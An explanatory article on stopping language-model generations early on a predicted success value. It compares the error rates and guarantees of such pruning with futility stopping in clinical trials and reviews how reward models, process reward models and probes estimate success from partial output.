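# Stopping AI generations early on a predicted value: error rates, guarantees and effects on training

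## Stopping a generation early: the terms and a worked example

Pruning a language model's output means stopping it partway and discarding it because a learned estimate of its chance of success is too low. This saves computation, which matters because reasoning models write thousands of tokens per answer and their developers often generate dozens of answers to the same question. It also discards some outputs that would have turned out right, and these losses are hard to observe.

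### Why many outputs for one prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the *prefix*, which is the text written so far. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length cap. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can give different outputs, and on a hard problem some will be right and others wrong. A finished output is a *success* if it passes a final check, such as whether its answer matches the known one or its code passes the tests.

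Two methods can use this randomness to raise accuracy by drawing several outputs. Majority voting returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N selection scores each of N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Generating N outputs takes roughly N times as much computation as generating one. Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026, *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*) drew 64 outputs per problem from a small model on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, using about 782,000 tokens per problem.

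Reinforcement learning also needs many outputs, which it uses as training data. Each complete sampled output is called a *rollout*. The model generates a batch of rollouts, a checker assigns each one a reward, the training step makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch.

A common way to do this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the DeepSeek-AI Team (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used to train the reasoning model R1. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of rollouts, typically gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and computes for rollout *i* an advantage

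A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. If 4 rollouts in a group of 16 are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though it took as much compute to generate as any other. The full objective also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and penalises drift away from a reference model. Because each rollout is graded relative to the others in its group, removing one changes the advantages of the rest.

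Fine-tuning on selected outputs is simpler. The DeepSeek team also sampled several responses per prompt and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples for the model to imitate. Wrong outputs never enter such a dataset, so pruning loses an example only when the output would have been correct. Under GRPO, wrong rollouts also carry information through their negative advantages, so pruning either a correct or an incorrect rollout can lose useful information.

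### What failures cost

Generation takes the largest share of the time in this kind of training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) cites earlier measurements that put rollouts at roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of training step time. Its own measurements are lower, at 49% on a workload of fairly short responses and 58% on one with longer reasoning. According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of rollouts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a model with 32 billion parameters. In the usual synchronous arrangement, the update has to wait for the slowest rollout, so a few very long outputs can leave much of the hardware idle.

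Failed outputs often take more than their share of this time. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, split a small reasoning model's outputs on competition mathematics into steps and had a stronger model, with human checks, mark where the reasoning first went wrong. Over 85% of these errors began in the first 30% of the output. The model then continued at length with steps that were individually plausible but built on the mistake. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave models counting tasks beyond the range they could handle reliably. The median correct output used about 2,100 reasoning tokens and the median wrong one about 2,700. Outputs that never produced a number used about 6,400, and nearly all of them ran into the token cap. Single failures can be much longer. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward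 Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) records a failed run of 94,254 tokens by DeepSeek V4 Pro, against 18,599 for a correct run on a different problem.

*DARTS* (2026) reports that, on complex prompts, correct responses are generally longer than incorrect ones, and the short responses often come from superficial errors or premature conclusions. A rule that simply cut off long outputs would do the most damage on the problems that need the most reasoning. To prune safely, developers need a signal that depends on the prefix's content.

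### The value of a prefix, and rules for pruning

The ideal signal is the prefix's *true value*: the probability that the model, continuing from that prefix, ends in success. In the notation of Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, with *x* for the prompt and *y*₁…*y*ₜ for the first *t* tokens,

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = P(success | x, y₁…yₜ).

Before the first token this is just the model's ordinary success rate on the prompt. Each further token can move it up or down.

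A prefix's true value is different from the outcome of any one rollout. A prefix with a value of 0.1 leads to success one time in ten, and its value is still 0.1 when it does. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) shows the difference by cutting rollouts at 90% of their reasoning and sampling new continuations from there. Some correct rollouts, especially short ones, had been lucky guesses from inconclusive reasoning, while a substantial fraction of the incorrect ones had been on the right path. Zhu and colleagues found a similar result when continuing from an earlier point, the last valid step before the error. For more than 20% of failed outputs, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer.

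The true value of a prefix can't be observed directly. Bi and colleagues approximate it by sampling 32 continuations from each prefix and counting how many are correct. This is practical for building a training set, but it takes too much computation to save any by stopping early. In use, it is replaced by a *value estimate*, a learned prediction of the true value, often made by a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input. The DeepSeek team were pessimistic about such predictions. They argued that long reasoning often revises or contradicts its own earlier content, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial response.

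A *pruning rule* uses the estimates to decide when to stop a generation. The simplest rule discards a generation as soon as its estimate falls below a threshold *c*. Davidov and colleagues derive this rule by assigning a fixed reward to stopping, which might reflect how useful it is to hand the question to a person or a stronger model. Continuing is then worthwhile only while the chance of success is at least as high as that reward. They prove that, given the true value, the rule earns at least as much expected reward as letting every generation finish.

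Even with a perfect estimate, the rule discards some generations that would have succeeded. Discarding one is called *false futility*, after the clinical-trial term for a study with too little chance of success to be worth continuing. Suppose the threshold is 0.05. Every discarded prefix had some chance of success below 5%, so if the rule discards thousands of them, a few would have succeeded. Better prediction can reduce their number, but it can't eliminate them as long as the rest of the output depends on chance.

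Keeping only the top-ranked few differs from applying a threshold, because whether a generation is finished depends on how it ranks against the others. Bi and colleagues generate 64 prefixes of 2,048 tokens, rank them by estimated promise and finish the best 8. With the small model on AIME 2024, this cut token use by 74% and raised average accuracy from 30.1% among all 64 outputs to 37.9% among the 8. But the rule always discards 56 prefixes, however good they are. On an easy prompt where 40 of the 64 would succeed, it loses at least 32 successes. It also finishes 8 generations on a hopeless prompt where all of them will fail. A threshold would let most prefixes through on the easy prompt and might stop all of them on the hopeless one. The lost successes hardly matter for voting, since 8 good outputs can determine the answer as well as 40 can, but they matter more if the outputs are meant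 to be training data.

Some rules aim to keep a mix of successes and failures rather than the likeliest successes. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune as You Generate*, prune rollouts during GRPO training, where a group made up entirely of successes is useless. Their method, ARROL, estimates each rollout's chance of success at 512 tokens and uses it to set the rollout's probability of continuing. These probabilities are chosen so that about half the rollouts continue and close to half of those are right. On an easy prompt, ARROL can therefore drop a rollout *because* it will probably succeed. Training ran 1.6 to 1.7 times faster, and average accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.0 points.

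Pruning also differs from another practice called early stopping, in which the software ends the reasoning and has the model answer at once, because the answer already seems settled or further thought seems unlikely to help. Zhu and colleagues do this late in an output: when the model is about to write a word such as "Wait", their method substitutes the marker that ends the reasoning. The model still gives an answer that someone can check, so a cut made too soon shows up as a wrong answer. A pruned generation has no final answer, so the results don't reveal a mistaken cut. The same signals may serve both purposes. *TRACES* (2026), which presents an early-stopping method that labels reasoning steps by type, reports more loops in incorrect reasoning than in correct reasoning and suggests using the labels to detect wrong outputs as well.

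### One thousand generations

In a made-up example, 300 of 1,000 generations would succeed if all were left to finish. Of those 300, 285 would reach the answer by a usual route, such as the standard method for that kind of problem, and 15 by an unusual one. A pruning rule discards 500 of the 1,000 generations, including 15 of the 300 that would have succeeded.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
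|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 15 | 485 | 500 |
| Finished | 285 | 215 | 500 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

This table gives two error rates, which are easy to confuse because both have 15 as the numerator. The *false-futility rate* is the share of would-be successes that the rule discards, here 15/300, or 5%. The *pruned-success share* is the share of discarded generations that would have succeeded, here 15/500, or 3%. The false-futility rate is the one that measures how much good output is lost.

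The two can come far apart. Suppose the prompts were much harder, so that only 30 of the 1,000 generations would succeed, and the rule again discarded 500, including 15 of the successes. The pruned-success share would still be 3%, which sounds harmless. The false-futility rate would be 15/30, and half of everything the model got right would be gone. What connects them is the identity

false-futility rate × overall success rate = pruned-success share × fraction discarded,

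which in the original example reads 5% × 30% = 3% × 50%. Both sides equal 1.5%, the 15 lost successes out of 1,000.

Meanwhile, accuracy has risen from 30% among all outputs to 57% (285/500) among the survivors. Papers on pruning tend to put this figure first. It is a fair measure of how well the rule separates promising prefixes from poor ones, but a bad measure of how many correct answers are lost. In one test by Davidov and colleagues, a small model called Phi-3 got 16% of its answers right on a set of olympiad problems. After the rule discarded 90% of the outputs, 64% of the survivors were right, so accuracy quadrupled. But per 1,000 outputs, only 64 of the original 160 correct answers survived, which is a false-futility rate of about 60%. Much of that loss was unavoidable, because only 100 outputs were kept.

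Accuracy among survivors also doesn't show *which* successes the rule discarded. Suppose that, of the 300 successes in the example, 285 used the usual reasoning and 15 used an unusual route. If the 15 successes that the rule discards were a random sample, about 14 would be usual and 1 unusual, leaving 271 and 14. The unusual route would still make up about 5% of the surviving successes. Now suppose that the value estimate scores unusual reasoning low, and that all 15 discarded successes are unusual. The survivors then include 285 successes by the usual route and none by the other. In both cases, accuracy among survivors is 57%, the false-futility rate is 5% and the pruned-success share is 3%. But in the second case, the false-futility rate is 0% for usual successes and 100% for unusual ones.

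This loss wouldn't matter to someone who wanted a single right answer. But a model trained on the survivors would see no successful example of the unusual route. Its developers couldn't discover this from the survivors alone, because those would consist of 285 successes and 215 failures regardless of how many successes the rule had stopped. To count the missing 15, or learn what kind of reasoning they contained, the developers would have to let some of the generations marked for stopping run to the end.

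## How clinical trials decide that continuing is futile

Statisticians who monitor clinical trials face much the same decision as a developer who stops AI generations early. A large trial can take years, and partway through, the results may suggest that the new treatment doesn't work. Stopping then saves money and spares patients a useless treatment. But early results are noisy, and a sponsor who stops too soon may abandon a treatment that works. Since the early 1980s, statisticians have had stopping rules with proven limits on how much they increase the risk of that mistake.

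### Interim analyses and repeated looks

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or to a control, such as a placebo. At the end, statisticians divide the observed difference between the groups by its standard error to get a z-score, and typically declare a benefit if it exceeds 1.96. If the treatment does nothing, the z-score still exceeds 1.96 by chance in 2.5% of trials. Declaring a benefit in such a case is a *type I error*. A *type II error* is failing to detect a real benefit. Before the trial, investigators choose the size of effect they want to be able to detect, called the planned effect. They then recruit enough patients to detect it with a probability of 80% or 90%, which is the trial's *power*. The type II error rate is therefore 20% or 10%.

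An *interim analysis* examines the outcomes before a trial reaches its planned size. Usually an outside board reads the results and advises the investigators. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulate a trial of a treatment that has no effect to show how much such results can change. About 41% of the way through, with 143 patients in each group, 45 patients had done well in one group and 29 in the other, a difference that would pass the usual test for significance (p = 0.042). At the end the gap was still 16 patients, but because the groups were much larger, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.212).

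Each extra look at a trial's data raises the chance of a false alarm. If a board took 20 independent looks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Looks at a single trial aren't independent, because each one includes all the data from the one before. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, give a figure of 6.4% for 20 equally spaced looks. They show that 18% is the worst case, which a trial approaches only if each look has many times as much data as the last. At the more familiar 5% level, five equally spaced looks already give a 14% chance of a false alarm, and the chance approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit. Ordinary doctors learned of the problem through a two-page note that the statistician Klim McPherson published in 1974. As Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount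 in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, he showed that ten looks at the 5% level raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 20%.

Those figures are for looks that can end a trial by declaring benefit, where the danger is a type I error. Each look that can end a trial for futility adds to the risk of a type II error, because a good treatment may happen to be doing badly at that point. Similarly, a pruning rule that checks a generation every few hundred tokens adds a risk at each check of stopping one that would have succeeded.

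### Conditional power

Statisticians typically judge futility by *conditional power*, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumed treatment effect. To compute it, they first calculate the fraction *t* of the trial's planned information collected so far, which is roughly the fraction of planned patients observed (or, in a survival trial, of planned deaths or other events). They then convert the current z-score into a B-value, *b* = √*t* × *z*, which equals the z-score when *t* reaches 1.

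The B-value is convenient because its future behaviour is simple. Write θ for the z-score one would expect at the end of the trial. Between now and then the B-value will change by a normally distributed amount with mean θ(1 − *t*) and variance 1 − *t*, whatever its path so far. Conditional power is therefore

CP = Φ( (b + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

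Everything in this formula is known except θ, which depends on how well the treatment works. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trial with 85% power, for which the planned effect gives θ = 3. Halfway through, the z-score is 0.3, so *b* is 0.212, compared with about 1.5 expected under the plan. The chance of success now depends almost entirely on the effect assumed for the remaining patients. The last row below applies the same formula to a treatment with no effect.

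| Assumed effect for the remaining patients | θ | Expected final z-score | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned effect | 3.00 | 1.71 | 0.36 |
| Effect observed so far | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| No effect (the null hypothesis) | 0 | 0.21 | under 0.01 |

The planned effect can be far too optimistic an assumption for calculating conditional power. Early in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested heart-rhythm drugs, 19 of 571 treated patients had suffered one of the events the trial was counting, against 3 of 576 on placebo. Proschan and colleagues calculate that conditional power was still 78%, assuming that the drugs cut the risk by 30%. It was that high because only about 5% of the expected events had occurred, so the results could still reverse, though there was no reason to expect that they would. A board can therefore have grounds to stop a trial for harm before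 conditional power is low enough to call it futile.

The observed effect has the opposite problem. Early in a trial, it is estimated from few patients, and a bad start lowers both the current B-value and the slope used to project it forward.

*Predictive power* averages conditional power over a probability distribution for θ instead of assuming one value. The statistician starts with a distribution and updates it with the trial's data. Proschan and colleagues work through a diet trial with 90% power under its planned effect. They centre the starting distribution on that effect but make it wide enough that it would carry only 10% of the weight when combined with a full trial's data. Before any patient enrols, predictive power is 66%, lower than 90% because the distribution allows for the planned effect being wrong. After a disappointing first 39% of the data, it falls to 38%, which lies between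 the conditional power that the formula above gives under the planned effect (76%) and under the observed one (21%).

### A limit on the power lost

*Stochastic curtailment* means stopping a trial whenever conditional power falls below a fixed level. If the calculation uses the planned effect, the resulting loss of power has a provable upper bound.

Suppose the planned effect is real. Let *b* now stand for the type II error rate if the trial always runs to the end. The board stops only when the probability of final failure, given the data so far, is at least *g*. Call a trial lost if it stops early, or if it runs to the end and fails. Of the trials that stop early, at least a share *g* would have failed anyway, since that was the condition for stopping them. Of those that run to the end and fail, all would have failed anyway. So at least a share *g* of all lost trials would have failed without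 the rule, and the trials that would have failed without the rule make up a fraction *b* of the total. Hence

g × P(lost) ≤ b, so P(lost) ≤ b/g.

With *b* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.80, the board stops when conditional power is 20% or less, and the overall type II error rate is at most 0.10/0.80 = 0.125. This bound holds for any number of looks, because a trial can stop only once and its conditional power is 20% or less at whichever look that happens.

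Of 1,000 trials of treatments that work as planned, 100 would fail by bad luck without any stopping, and the rule raises that number to at most 125. It therefore stops at most 25 of the 900 trials that would have succeeded, a false-futility rate of at most 2.8%. If the board monitors continuously, exactly 125 trials are lost. All of them stop early, and 20% of them, or 25, would have succeeded. The other 100 would have failed anyway, so stopping them does not reduce power. *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints* sets separate limits on how often a trial of an effective treatment stops for futility (the 125 here) and how much power is lost by stopping (the 25).

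The result comes from Lan, Simon and Halperin's *Stochastically curtailed tests in long-term clinical trials* (1982), and Proschan and colleagues prove it for continuous monitoring. A corresponding result applies to stopping for benefit, with conditional power computed under the null hypothesis and the type I error rate in place of *b*. Halperin, Lan and colleagues worked out the details for trials with yes-or-no outcomes in a companion paper, *An aid to data monitoring in long-term clinical trials* (1982). They cautioned that the results depend on assumptions about the data still to come.

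### When the assumed effect is the observed one

The proof requires the probability of failure to be calculated assuming the planned effect is real. If a board uses the observed effect instead, the limit no longer applies. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculated the type II error rate for a trial with 90% power that stops whenever conditional power under the current trend drops below 20%. With two equally spaced looks, counting the final one, the rate is 14.7%. With six looks and the same threshold, it is 30.6%, so the rule stops about 23% of the trials that would have succeeded.

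LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the drug nintedanib in lung cancer, used this kind of rule. In March 2011, with 346 of a planned 713 events recorded, conditional power under the observed trend was 10%. Enrolment stopped on the monitoring board's recommendation, but follow-up of the enrolled patients continued, and by July 2012 the drug had shown a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.0435). Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculated that conditional power under the planned effect was about 62% at the time of the decision.

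The choice of assumption may be only part of the explanation. The interim look used the treating investigators' judgements of whether the cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used a central review. A later reanalysis also pointed to imbalances between the groups and to chance. In that reanalysis, conditional power was computed at seven points in the trial and fell below 20% only around the time the board looked, and only when it was based on the investigators' judgements.

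*Reverse conditional power* doesn't require assuming an effect. It is the share of trials ending barely significant that would have had interim results as bad as those observed, or worse. Like the false-futility rate, it is calculated only among trials that succeed. For LUME-Lung 2 it was 19%, far above the 2.5% level that Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest for stopping. With that level and six looks, a trial with 90% power has a type II error rate of 11.2%.

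A third approach fixes the acceptable error first and derives the thresholds from it. In *beta-spending* (beta being the usual symbol for the type II error rate), the investigators decide how much of the total error the trial may have used up by each point. One popular family of schedules is

β*(t) = β × (1 − e^(−γt)) / (1 − e^(−γ)),

where β is the total and γ sets how early the trial spends it. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues compare schedules for a total of 15% and four equally spaced looks. With γ = −4, the trial spends only about 0.5 percentage points by the first look, and can stop there only if the treatment group is doing clearly worse (a z-score of −1.06 or lower). With γ = +2 it spends nearly 7 points by then, and can stop even if the treatment is slightly ahead, at a z-score of 0.28. To keep the total at 15%, the aggressive schedule needs about 34% more patients than the cautious one.

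Emerson, Kittelson and Gillen (2005), in *On the Use of Stochastic Curtailment in Group Sequential Clinical Trials*, would rather not use conditional power as a criterion. Any threshold on conditional power corresponds to some threshold on the z-score, the p-value or the estimated effect, so the choice of scale hardly matters. They would judge the whole rule by how much power it loses and how much it reduces the average number of patients. They answer collaborators' requests for conditional power by showing the conflicting values that different assumptions produce, and they report that no group has ever asked again.

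That seems right as advice on how to judge a rule. In the two calculations above, a 20% threshold reduces power by at most 2.5 points under one assumption and 20.6 under the other, so a board can learn very little from the threshold alone.

### Binding and non-binding rules

A *binding* futility rule requires investigators to stop when the results cross the boundary, while a *non-binding* rule lets them continue. Lachin (2005) explains in *A review of methods for futility stopping based on conditional power* that futility stopping raises the type II error rate but lowers the type I error rate, because it stops some trials that would have ended in a false claim of benefit. Investigators could use this reduction in type I error to make the final test for benefit a little easier to pass. But if they then ignored the futility boundary even occasionally, the type I error rate could rise above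 its stated level. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues advise against the adjustment for this reason.

Trialists generally treat futility rules as advice. SHINE, a trial of intensive glucose control after stroke, was planned with 1,400 patients and four interim looks, each with a non-binding futility boundary. The investigators stopped it for futility after the fourth look, with 1,151 patients enrolled. In the intensive group, 20.5% of patients had a favourable outcome, compared with 21.6% in the standard group. The draft international guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials*, published by the US drug regulator, the FDA, in September 2025, also favours non-binding rules. In its comments on the draft, the MRC Biostatistics Unit at Cambridge asked for a clearer explanation of the reasons for this preference.

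Continuing a trial after it crosses a futility boundary can be justified. If all the patients have already enrolled, finishing may cost little, and the trial may still yield information about safety. A negative result can also be useful, because if doctors already use a treatment widely, only a completed trial may persuade them that it doesn't work. Developers using GRPO have a similar reason to let some failing rollouts finish, since the model also learns from incorrect rollouts.

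### Trials that stopped

In practice, decisions to stop are often much less formal than these methods suggest. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) covers 52 randomised trials that stopped for futility, most of them found by searching publications from 2010 to 2017. Most tested drugs, and the median planned size was 209 patients. Only 38 had clearly planned an interim analysis in advance, and 30 had not defined any stopping rule. Forty-one had exactly one interim analysis, typically about halfway through.

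Eleven of the trials reported their conditional power. The researchers could calculate it for 25 more, but the publications for the other 16 gave too little information. Of the 25, 23 had conditional power below 15% if the observed trend continued. If the treatment instead had the effect assumed when the trial was planned, only 8 were below 15%, 7 were between 15% and 30%, 4 were between 30% and 50%, and 6 were above 50%.

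Walter and colleagues conclude that stopping was probably reasonable in most cases, provided the early data were representative of what would have followed. That is a big assumption, and the survey can't test it because it includes only trials that stopped. Nobody knows how many of the six would have succeeded if they had continued. Investigators in 21 of the trials kept collecting data after the last interim look, and one of these trials ended with slightly more patients than planned, which defeats the purpose of stopping.

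Stopping too rarely also has a downside. Walter and colleagues cite a simulation based on publicly funded British trials, in which a single interim analysis with a 30% threshold would have correctly stopped 10 of 33 trials that continued and found no benefit.

Futility stopping also distorts estimates of how well treatments work. In a made-up example, a treatment has a true effect of 4 points, and each half of the trial independently gives an estimate of 2 or 6 with equal probability. The board stops the trial if the first half gives 2, so the estimate from every stopped trial is 2, which is too low. Every completed trial had a first-half estimate of 6. Averaging that with a second-half estimate of 2 or 6 gives 4 or 6, so the mean for completed trials is 5, which is too high. The mean over all trials is 3.5 rather than 4 because the stopped trials never collected the later data that would,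 on average, have raised their estimates.

Walter and colleagues derived the same three biases for realistic trials in earlier work. The overall bias is usually small because a well-designed trial of an effective treatment seldom stops for futility, but an individual trial that does stop can substantially understate the effect.

### What carries over to model outputs

The proof of the b/g limit never uses the normal distribution. It needs only that each stop happens when the true probability of failure is at least *g*, so it applies equally to a rule that prunes a generation when its true value falls to a threshold *c*. With *g* = 1 − *c*, and *s* for the overall success rate without pruning, the limit becomes

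false-futility rate ≤ c(1 − s) / ((1 − c)s).

The share of successes the rule can lose depends heavily on the success rate. With a threshold of 0.05, it loses at most 0.6% of successes if 90% of generations would succeed, and at most 12% if 30% would. The maximum loss rises to 47% at a success rate of 10%, and to 100% at 5%. Investigators design trials to have 80% or 90% power, so stochastic curtailment appears to lose few successes in medicine. A model working on hard problems may be right far less often, and the same rule can then lose a large share of its correct answers even when the true value is known exactly.

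Nobody knows the true value exactly. A trial's statistic combines data from many patients, so its distribution is approximately known and the only serious uncertainty is the size of the effect. No formula describes the errors of a learned value estimate, and they may be larger for some kinds of reasoning than for others. Pruning on such an estimate is like monitoring a trial on the assumption that its observed trend will continue. A temporary dip is enough to end the run, and frequent checks make this more likely. If each check independently had a 1% chance of wrongly discarding a generation that was going to succeed, 100 checks would discard 63% of the successes. Errors at neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, which would reduce this figure by an amount that has to be measured. E-processes, which are running measures of evidence, allow error guarantees that hold under constant checking,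 though they require assumptions of their own.

Pruning rules are also binding in practice, since software applies them without a board to consider the circumstances. This helps in one respect, because the rule that developers test is exactly the rule that runs, and it runs often enough for them to measure its mistakes on a random sample. A trial's board decides only once and usually never learns what would have happened otherwise.

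Losses also accumulate when stopping decisions are repeated. Walter and colleagues worry that a disappointing truncated trial discourages others from testing the same treatment again, so one mistaken stop can end research on it. Such feedback is part of reinforcement learning, because the generations that are not stopped shape the next model. A value estimate fitted to the old model's outputs is then used to evaluate the new model's outputs.

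## How success is predicted from partial output

To apply a pruning rule, developers need a score for each unfinished output. They can get one in four main ways. They can run a reward model, a separate network that scores text, on the partial output. They can also run a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. They can measure the generating model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to its own tokens. Or they can train a small network, called a *probe*, to predict success from the generating model's internal activations.

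| Source of the score | Input | Training label | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt and text so far | Usually people's preferences between finished responses | A separate model reads all the text |
| Process reward model | Problem and steps so far | Whether each step is valid, or how often continuations from it succeed | A separate model reads all the text |
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the tokens so far | None | Almost nothing |
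| Probe | Internal activations | Whether the final answer was right, or how often continuations succeed | Very little, once trained |

The meaning of a predictor's score depends on the labels used to train it. A network trained to predict which finished responses people prefer may rank unfinished ones sensibly, but its score isn't a probability of success.

### A reward model on unfinished text

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model to reduce the compute needed for best-of-N selection. The method starts far more responses than a GPU has the memory to finish. Whenever the memory is nearly full, the reward model scores every partial response, the software discards a fixed fraction from the bottom of the ranking, and the rest continue. The method returns the finished response with the highest score.

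The method relies on early scores resembling final ones. For one prompt, the researchers generated 1,000 responses and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. They could have saved about 85.5% of the tokens, without losing the response that finished with the highest score, by dropping every response whose early score was lower than that response's. That cutoff isn't known in advance, so the method discards a fixed fraction of responses instead.

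With this method, a single GPU reached rewards that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. But the prompts were general instructions and the aim was only a high score. Discarding the best of several thousand responses does little harm if the next best is nearly as good, but on a hard mathematics problem only one response may be correct. Sun and colleagues also noted that reward models normally learn from full responses, and that the link between early and final scores probably varies by prompt. They suggested training reward models to predict the expected final score from any point in a response.

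### A process reward model in the middle of a step

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies early rejection to beam search, which builds solutions one step at a time. In the usual version, the language model writes the next step for each of N candidates, and a process reward model scores the finished steps. The search keeps the best N/M candidates and samples M continuations of each to get back to N. Cheshmi and colleagues instead run the reward model after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a step, and finish the step only for the top N/M candidates.

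Their hypothesis is that process reward models are also "partial reward models". If P_i is candidate *i*'s score partway through the step and F_i its score at the end, then

F_i = g(P_i) + η_i,

where *g* is an increasing function and η_i is noise with a mean of zero. Across candidates, the correlation between the two scores was about 0.78 after 32 tokens and over 0.9 after 64.

They also derive a bound on the chance of discarding the candidate that would have finished the step with the highest score. Let Δ be the smallest gap between that candidate's expected partial score and any rival's, and let σ measure the noise. To be discarded, the best candidate has to fall behind at least one rival. The chance of falling behind any particular rival is at most e^(−Δ²/4σ²), and there are N − 1 rivals, so

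P(best candidate discarded) ≤ (N − 1) e^(−Δ²/4σ²).

Cheshmi and colleagues conclude that the risk is negligible when the gap Δ is appreciable and the noise σ is modest. But with 64 candidates, the bound is below 5% only if Δ is at least 5.3 times σ. If Δ is twice σ, the bound is 23, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The gap will often be small because it is measured to the closest of the 63 other candidates.

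Δ may not be positive. Candidates sampled from the same prompt all have the same expected score before sampling starts, which makes Δ zero. A positive Δ requires giving each candidate its own expected score and assuming that the eventual winner has the highest, which is most of what the bound was supposed to prove. The proof also assumes independent noise in the partial scores, while the hypothesis describes noise in the final scores. Candidates that branch from the same earlier step share most of their text, so their errors are probably correlated.

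The paper's abstract describes the risk as falling exponentially with the length of the partial text, but length doesn't appear in the bound. The exponential fall would follow if a score were a sum of independent contributions from each token, because the gap would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens, while the noise would grow only with the square root of that number. But a process reward model's score is a number between 0 and 1, and a single sign error can lower it.

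Even if every assumption held, the bound would cover only agreement between two scores from the same reward model. F_i is the score at the end of the current step, so the bound doesn't limit the chance of discarding a correct solution that the reward model scores too low.

The accuracy results are mixed. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B with 64 candidates improved from 58.8% to 66.1% when the reward model scored each step at 128 tokens, and computation fell by 64%. On SAT questions, Llama-3.2-3B with 4 candidates and a smaller reward model dropped from 40.4% to 32.2% with the same 128-token check. With a 64-token check, it dropped only to 38.5%. Cheshmi and colleagues summarise their results as savings without a loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell in both Llama settings. If selecting on partial scores leads to better answers than selecting on full-step scores, as it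 did for Qwen, then the full-step score was a poor guide to correctness, and a theoretical bound on disagreement with it is less useful.

### Stopping below a fallback reward

Davidov and colleagues start with the true value. Their threshold rule stops a generation as soon as this value falls below a fixed fallback reward *r*, where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

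Suppose *r* is 0.2. Of 100 generations, 60 reach a prefix with a value of 0.05, and the other 40 reach one with a value of 0.8. Finishing all of them earns 60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.8 = 35 on average. Stopping the 60 earns 60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.8 = 44. The rule gives up about 3 correct answers and collects 12 in fallback rewards. In general, its advantage over never stopping is the average of

(r − value at the moment of stopping)

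over all generations, counting zero for those that finish. This can't be negative, because the rule stops only when the value is below *r*. With an estimate in place of the exact value, it can be. A prefix with an estimated value of 0.05 and a true value of 0.3 costs 0.1 in expected reward when the rule stops it.

The reward doesn't account for the computation used. If values drift down slowly, the rule stops each generation just below *r* and increases the reward very little, though the tokens saved may still be very valuable. Davidov and colleagues prove that stopping after generation has begun gains at most the largest change that one token can make to the value.

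The rule can also stop too soon, even when it has the exact value. Take a prefix with a value of 0.15 and the same fallback reward of 0.2. Suppose that 500 tokens later its value will be 0.6 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise. Stopping now earns 0.2. Waiting, and then stopping only if the value has fallen to 0, earns ¼ × 0.6 + ¾ × 0.2 = 0.3. The difference of 0.1 is what Davidov and colleagues call the *expected recovery surplus*. For a rival rule that checks only once, just before token *k*, the surplus is the average of

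max(V − r, 0)

over generations that the continuous rule had already stopped, where *V* is the value they would have had at the check. Generations that were still running count as zero.

They prove that the continuous rule earns at least as much as the single check minus this surplus. It therefore always does at least as well as a check on the prompt alone, since it can't stop anything earlier than that. It also does at least as well as a later check if low-value prefixes never recover. They prove that it is the best possible rule only if the language model already produces the best possible answers. Reasoning models sometimes recover from mistakes, so the rule would cause some false futility even with a perfect estimate, because it stops without waiting for a recovery. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the price of the extra tokens, which the framework leaves out.

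### A probe trained on final answers

Davidov and colleagues estimate the value with a two-layer probe, which they train on the activations of the language model's last layer. They let the model finish many outputs, then label every prefix of an output 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. ARROL, the GRPO pruning method described earlier, also uses a small learned predictor, called a quality head.

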